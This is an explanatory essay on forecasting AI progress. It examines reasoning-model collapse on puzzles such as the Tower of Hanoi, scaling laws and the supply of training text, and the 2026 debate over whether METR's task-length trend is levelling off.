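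Taken alone, the first result implies that language models will fail at long chains of dependent steps, whatever their training data. This still applies to a model that has to answer immediately. But since 2024 developers have sold reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. These models can follow longer chains by writing more steps, much as a chip maker can print a finer pattern by using more exposures. Tracking ten thousand swaps of the cups may take ten thousand written steps.

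The second result shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a trained model may still make a mistake somewhere in ten thousand steps, so only experiments can show how far real models get. Multilayer perceptrons were in the same position in 1969.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules:

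- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.
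- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, running each puzzle 25 times per model and checking every move with a simulator. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt supplied a method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

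The most prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). According to its acknowledgements, the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Its most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the test counted every such case as a failure. Apple's researchers later dropped these cases, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

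Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, listing every move for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple's researchers allowed Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before they reached the limit and suggested that they cut their answers short, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can't be the whole explanation either, because Apple's researchers found that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

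Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Apple's researchers object that such programs are common in training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That objection is fair if the question is how a model reasons, but a forecaster who wants to know whether an AI system can produce the answer should count the program as a solution.

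### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden collapse can look like proof of a hidden ceiling, but a small, constant rate of error would produce one too. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving a puzzle with n disks is

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
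| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but almost no nine-disk ones. Cutting its error rate tenfold lets it handle only about three more disks at the same success rate. Errors compound over many steps, as they do for driverless cars, but here each added disk roughly doubles the number of steps.

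Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, overlook this when they interpret their results. They gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They reason that a model that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. Yet they use the formula above to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi should collapse sharply. Accuracy would also collapse sharply for a model that followed the right algorithm but occasionally slipped.

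Real errors are not quite so regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies build up along the text until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions it reduces to

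accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. They tested the full formula on eight tasks with three models and some 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, though it failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses, and if they are right, the length at which a model fails depends on its noise rate, which developers can reduce.

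### Later results on long puzzles

The quickest way past Apple's limit was to change how people use the models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. A surrounding program asked it for one move at a time, showing it only the strategy and the current position, and repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead. If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through s steps with a lead of k votes is at least

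(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, this gives 99.9% for the whole million-move puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (2026) found this in Checker Jumping. Most moves were easy for the models, but on a few hard ones o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. With this method and the strategy supplied in the prompt, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each, or 323 moves. In Apple's 2025 experiments, models had collapsed with only four of each colour, or 24 moves. The hard moves also differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the models than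 from the puzzle.

Newer models' reasoning still collapses when they have to work without tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different task, in which a hidden rule combines a long list of terms by exclusive-or. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 examples, and has to work out the next term. It must cancel the effect of every known term in each example, so the calculation gets longer as the number of known terms grows.

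| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, unaided | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, unaided | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would succeed once in 220 tries. To test whether running the code made the difference, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with a program, then gave them the next step without letting them run any code. The models could still see the working program, but their accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

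The collapse is real and persists in 2026 models, but only when the model must do everything itself, a restriction few people would impose when using AI for long calculations.

### Four questions for an impossibility result

A forecaster can test a claimed impossibility by asking how well its conditions match those of the forecast.

A proved limit may cover fewer systems than a forecast does. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, while a forecast might concern any machine that someone could build by the forecast date, including a language model connected to a computer that runs its code.

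A forecaster should check which resources a limit allows. The transformer theorem applies to models that write no steps before answering, and the models in Apple's test could not use an outside program. When extra steps or repeated votes lift a limit, the forecaster should also work out how much computation they require. Meyerson and colleagues needed more than three million calls to a model to solve a puzzle that a short program solves almost instantly.

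**Does it require an exact answer?** A perceptron that cannot compute exclusive-or can get three of the four cases right. That is useless in a logic circuit, but many practical tasks tolerate some error. Lawsen points out that in Blocks World a program can quickly find a plan close to the shortest, but no known method quickly finds the shortest plan in every case.

A limit proved for the worst case may not hold for typical cases. Combinatorial explosion is still a serious obstacle to any program that must solve every instance of a hard problem. But the programs chip designers use routinely solve logic problems with very many variables, because those problems have structure the programs can exploit.

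If the conditions match on all four counts, the forecaster should rule out the advance for that system. If they don't, the theorem can't be used to predict how long a workaround will take to find. For perceptrons, the workaround was multilayer networks trained with backpropagation, which became popular 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book. For transformers there was almost no delay, because researchers were already getting models to write out their steps in 2022, before theorists had proved how much this adds to what the models can do.

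## Language models and the supply of training data

Even when a proof shows that suitable weights exist, a developer still has to find them, which for a language model means training on trillions of words of text. Since 2022, researchers have tried to forecast when the public supply of text will run out. In late 2024, many observers thought the effects of a shortage were already visible, but AI systems improved faster over the next 21 months than they had before.

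### The scaling law

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%.

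Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss (not the level an advance needs), N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of tokens of text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss.

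Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from a published graph and found that DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse.

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

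Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the refitted constants, the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with scale because a and b are nearly equal. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore requires a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. Under a rule from 2020, the same increase required only about three times as much text. The higher requirement is one reason the data supply became an urgent question in 2022.

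DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much computation as the company's earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Under the refitted formula, a lack of text accounted for over 70% of Gopher's avoidable loss.

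### What happens when the text stops growing

The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the refitted constants. In one column, developers increase model size and the amount of training text together. In the other, they have no additional text and use all the extra computation to train a larger model.

| Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Loss above E, text growing | Loss above E, text fixed |
|---|---|---|
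| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.076 |

With the text fixed, the third term of the formula stays at 0.075 however large the model becomes, which sets a lower limit on the loss. A developer with unlimited text would reach that limit with about 60 times Chinchilla's computation. A developer who runs out of text can therefore still lower the loss by enlarging the model, but soon has little left to gain.

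The formula is much less reliable about exact distances. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fitted each of four published sets of training results at least as well as those from the standard method. At scales far beyond the data, the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated. The floor, E, is uncertain too, since the published constants put Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 above it and the refitted ones about 0.16.

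### Why the floor is not a known limit on ability

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. For example, nobody can know which surname a novelist will pick for the next character. E therefore limits how well any model can predict text. But predicting text may require other abilities, such as finding a proof in order to predict its last line, so a forecaster would have to know what a near-perfect predictor of text could do to turn E into a limit on ability.

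The average loss also hides abilities that matter. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 99%. It has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but its loss falls by only 0.001 × ln(99), or 0.0046, which is about 0.2% of Chinchilla's loss.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared the test scores of thousands of models with the computation used to pre-train them. On knowledge tests, models that had only been pre-trained scored close to the best models with further training. They scored far below those models on hard mathematics, where some larger pre-trained models did worse than smaller ones. A forecast of the loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a finished model will reason.

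### Forecasts of when public text runs out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the first detailed forecast of when training text would run out, for the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest training sets then held about 2 trillion words, and their size was doubling every 16 months. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion), growing by only 4% to 5% a year. Training sets would reach 9 trillion words after about 2.2 doublings, or in less than three years, and the team concluded that developers would probably exhaust the high-quality stock before 2026. Their estimates of the stock of low-quality text spanned a factor of a thousand, and they expected it to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

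By 2024 Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words, more than the central estimate of the high-quality text available.

The forecasters revised their estimate the same year. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, puts the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 and 1,000 trillion. The 2022 figure was about 10 trillion. Two findings account for most of the change:

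- Researchers had found that ordinary web pages, if carefully filtered, could train a model better than books and papers. Since there are far more web pages, this raised the estimate fivefold.
- Others had shown that a model can read the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which raised the effective stock another two to five times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studied training under such a shortage.

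The new median date for exhaustion was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock had moved the median only four years later, because consumption was doubling so quickly.

The date when the text runs out also depends on how developers train their models. Small models cost less to run, so companies often train them on more than the 20 tokens per parameter that would make the best use of the training budget. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained at about ten times that ratio. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 if the largest models were trained at five times the 20-token ratio, and until 2025 if they were trained at a hundred times.

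Finding more human text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social networks could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay running out of text by only a year and a half, and using them would violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would add text even more slowly. Ten million people typing eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

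Even so, the forecasters did not predict that progress would stop in 2028. They thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage, and considered AI-generated text one of the most promising options.

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The next month he told a research conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, replied to the reports by posting that there was no wall.

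OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that its pre-training used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 87%. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and stopped offering it to them that July.

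GPT-4.5 was good evidence that pre-training alone had become an expensive way to improve a model's reasoning. It was weaker evidence that scaling had reached a limit, because the scaling law had always implied diminishing returns. When model size and the amount of training text grow together, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so each step costs ten times as much as the last and gains less. Public text had not run out either, since Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens were 5% of the estimated stock. A shortage of the best text may have contributed to the retreat from GPT-4.5, but cost alone is enough to explain it.

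### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers had already begun to improve models in another way, through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks each answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful reasoning more likely. Because the model generates its own training material, the developer needs problems and a way to check answers instead of more text from the internet.

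OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the slowdown reports. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner test, in which it applied only reinforcement learning to a model that had finished pre-training. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

Reasoning models also benefit from more computation per answer. On that competition, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

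Text written by models was plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on such output can drift towards uniform, unrealistic text. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Training on model output succeeded most clearly in fields such as mathematics, programming and games, where a program can discard the wrong answers.

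The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026 improvements were increasingly coming from techniques applied after pre-training, although more computation in pre-training was still improving models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is useful for checking whether overall progress slowed. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks.

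Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before the slowdown debate peaked and by about 25 points in the 21 months after. The switch to reasoning models cannot explain the second rise as a single jump, because o1, the starting point for that period, was already a reasoning model.

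The prediction in late 2024 that AI progress was about to level off was therefore wrong, at least about what benchmarks measure. It may well have been true, though, that pre-training was giving smaller returns. The index cannot separate the contribution of pre-training from that of other methods, and it leans towards problems with definite answers, where reinforcement learning helps most.

### Whether the substitute has its own limit

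On one reading, the limit on human text was real, but engineers found another way to keep making progress, as they had in optical lithography. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. But they also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

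The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to learn. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether the answer was right. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average mark carries about 0.08 bits. Longer tasks make this worse, because the model has to write more for each mark.

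Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that developers would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer. The early increases were affordable because reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training at first. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase is a major expense. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

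However, the number of bits a model learns is an imperfect measure of how useful its training is. Much of what it learns in pre-training concerns wording, while a grade on its answer to a hard problem bears directly on the ability the developer wants. DeepSeek's result shows how much a model can gain from such grades. Ord's argument supports a forecast of rising costs better than it supports a limit on ability, and developers' spending on computation was still growing quickly in 2026.

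Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the scarce input is reliable checking rather than text, and that an imperfect checker limits what a model can learn. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. For every 100 right answers it accepts 198 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. The checker has to be more accurate when the problems are harder. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, and their proposal to use online commerce as a source of checkable outcomes suits their employer, but the point about checkers doesn't depend on that proposal.

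Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the substitute has worked unevenly. They tracked the best scores that models achieved for a given amount of pre-training computation from 2024 to early 2025. Those scores kept rising on hard mathematics but hardly changed on four of the six tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. Most of the 2026 achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are also in mathematics and programming.

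If checking answers is the next input limit, progress should slow first in work that no program can grade, such as judging a business plan or choosing a research question. The Capabilities Index would be slow to show this slowdown, because such work is hard to turn into a benchmark.

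## The 2026 dispute over whether AI task length is levelling off

The best-known measure of AI progress also relies mostly on work that a program can grade. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which had grown exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth might already be levelling off. Within weeks, METR measured a model far above the ceiling implied by their simplest curve, but it was running out of tasks long enough to determine how far above.

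### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, so a two-hour task is still a two-hour task if a model finishes it in ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that paid professionals attempt most of the tasks, and that METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

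p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is 30 minutes.

METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and draws a straight line through them. In its March 2025 study, this gave a doubling time of about seven months. One of the study's main authors says in a later METR note that the line reaches a month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030. The same author warns against taking single values literally, having no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

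### The logistic fit and its ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in minutes, which was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, five months before the last model came out.

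The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its level at the inflection point. METR had put o3, released that April, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109, so the level in early June was about 100 minutes and the ceiling about 200. A more careful estimate, which keeps the inflection point at 6 June and fits the curve to the last five models, gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. Month-long tasks are 5.6 doublings above that. If the curve was right, this limit would prevent METR's forecast for 2030 from ever coming true.

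The fit came out this way largely because of how it counts errors. Suppose a curve predicts twice the measured horizon for each of three models:

| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 3,136 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 29,929 | 1 |

When a curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, the same proportional error adds about a thousand times as much to the squared error for the latest model as for GPT-4, so the early models have almost no effect on the fit. The curve with the 210-minute ceiling gives GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, which is some thirty times too low but adds less than 2 to the average squared error. METR's exponential has an average squared error of 340, all of which could come from a single error of 71 minutes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, less than one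 doubling.

The longest task horizon grew from 56 minutes in February 2025 to 173 minutes in November, doubling every five and a half months, faster than the long-run trend. But growth was fastest early in the year, and from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the doubling time was about eight months. Someone looking at the data that winter could reasonably have suspected a mild slowdown, but not a ceiling just above the latest model.

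By 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had already added a higher value to its tracker, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That measurement was too imprecise to rule out a ceiling of 210 minutes, but adding it to the data for the last five models gives a best-fitting curve with no ceiling, because raising the ceiling always improves the fit. METR cites this sensitivity as a reason not to fit a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues also described an inflection point close to the latest data as the typical error.

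### A base curve multiplied by a reasoning curve

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the simple fit. They also proposed a second model that gives a reason for the slowdown:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base term represents what a language model can do without special training in reasoning. The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models, which began with o1 in September 2024. Each term follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. On this account, the gains from larger models and more data were fading when reasoning models arrived and kept the total growing. In the fit, the base curve's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the inflection point in the simple fit.

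Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version, in which several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. With three such curves, the product at first grows at three times the rate of a single one, and that multiple falls to two, then one, then zero as each curve levels off. The history of aircraft speed has a similar shape. But the final plateau in the theorem follows from assuming that no fourth curve joins. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

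The second model's average squared error was 204, lower than METR's 340. When Ge and colleagues replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they took as support for levelling off. The support is weak because the exponential version becomes METR's curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have scored about 340. It scored far worse because the software fitted the curves to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, while the score measured errors in minutes.

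Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimised different quantities. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous one. The preprint's title was a question, but the version listed for the ICML machine-learning conference has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

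### The models that followed

| Model | METR published | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Multiple of the 3.5-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 | 5.3–66 | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 | At least 4.6 |

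The Opus 4.6 value comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview value comes from a report by The Decoder, cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the first two, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while GPT-4's fell by 35%. The doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which it said had inflated recent values by up to 20%.

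Even so, the ceiling of three and a half hours is too low. If the new tasks raised Opus 4.6's measured horizon as much as they raised GPT-5's, its horizon on the old tasks would still be nearly eight hours. Going from 16 hours to month-long tasks takes 3.4 doublings, which is about 15 months at the doubling time since 2023, or 22 months at the long-run rate.

People who had extended the exponential were also too cautious. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. But Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes from the estimate's wide interval that nobody could tell whether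 the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the Pennsylvania paper at the top of a list of mistaken predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of forecasts of solar power and birth rates. He reproduced a chart on which the next model released sits far above the fitted curve. He argues that a trend doesn't bend just because someone analyses it, and that someone with no theory of what drives it should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has.

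Alexander is right about the simple fit, but his chart doesn't show whether the second model is wrong. That model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when it begins to flatten. Opus 4.6 was well above both curves in February, which shows that both started too low but is little evidence of what would happen after July. Ge and colleagues had also asked for their curves to be judged on later data.

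An argument about what would cause growth to slow would be stronger than either curve fit. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending. This is close to Toby Ord's argument about cost, and it doesn't require finding a ceiling in the early part of a curve.

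### Whether the answer depends on the measure

Two reanalyses late in 2026 tested how much of the trend comes from METR's methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if more skilled people did the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

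The other reanalysis is Fithian's (2026) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which questions whether equal percentage increases in time horizon represent equal progress. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this measure, the rise from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40-minute one overstated the progress of 2023 and 2024, while the tenfold rise after that took a larger improvement. This counts against the idea that models were levelling off in 2025.

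A separate METR investigation found faster progress on a measure that doesn't use how long tasks take humans. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only one company.

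The sceptics' better evidence concerns reliability and real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends look very similar. But METR reads both values off the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement and the reply is weaker than it seems.

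OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks from the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, from a level far below METR's. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both results are rough because they extrapolate from only two points, and the 80% horizon is much further from the data.

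The flat 80% result is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Ramez Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam concludes that the benchmarks mislead because they favour clear-cut tasks. The figures support him on the level of ability, especially reliable ability. They don't show that progress on real work has stopped, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

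### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the task set includes tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the point of 50% success lies at or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain the fitted curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

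Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model can do exactly half of all tasks of that length. If it is tested on five of them chosen at random, there is a 94% chance that it will complete between one and four, so its measured success rate could easily be 20% or 80%. Trying each task six times gives only limited help, because a model often succeeds at a given task every time or never. Among tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third.

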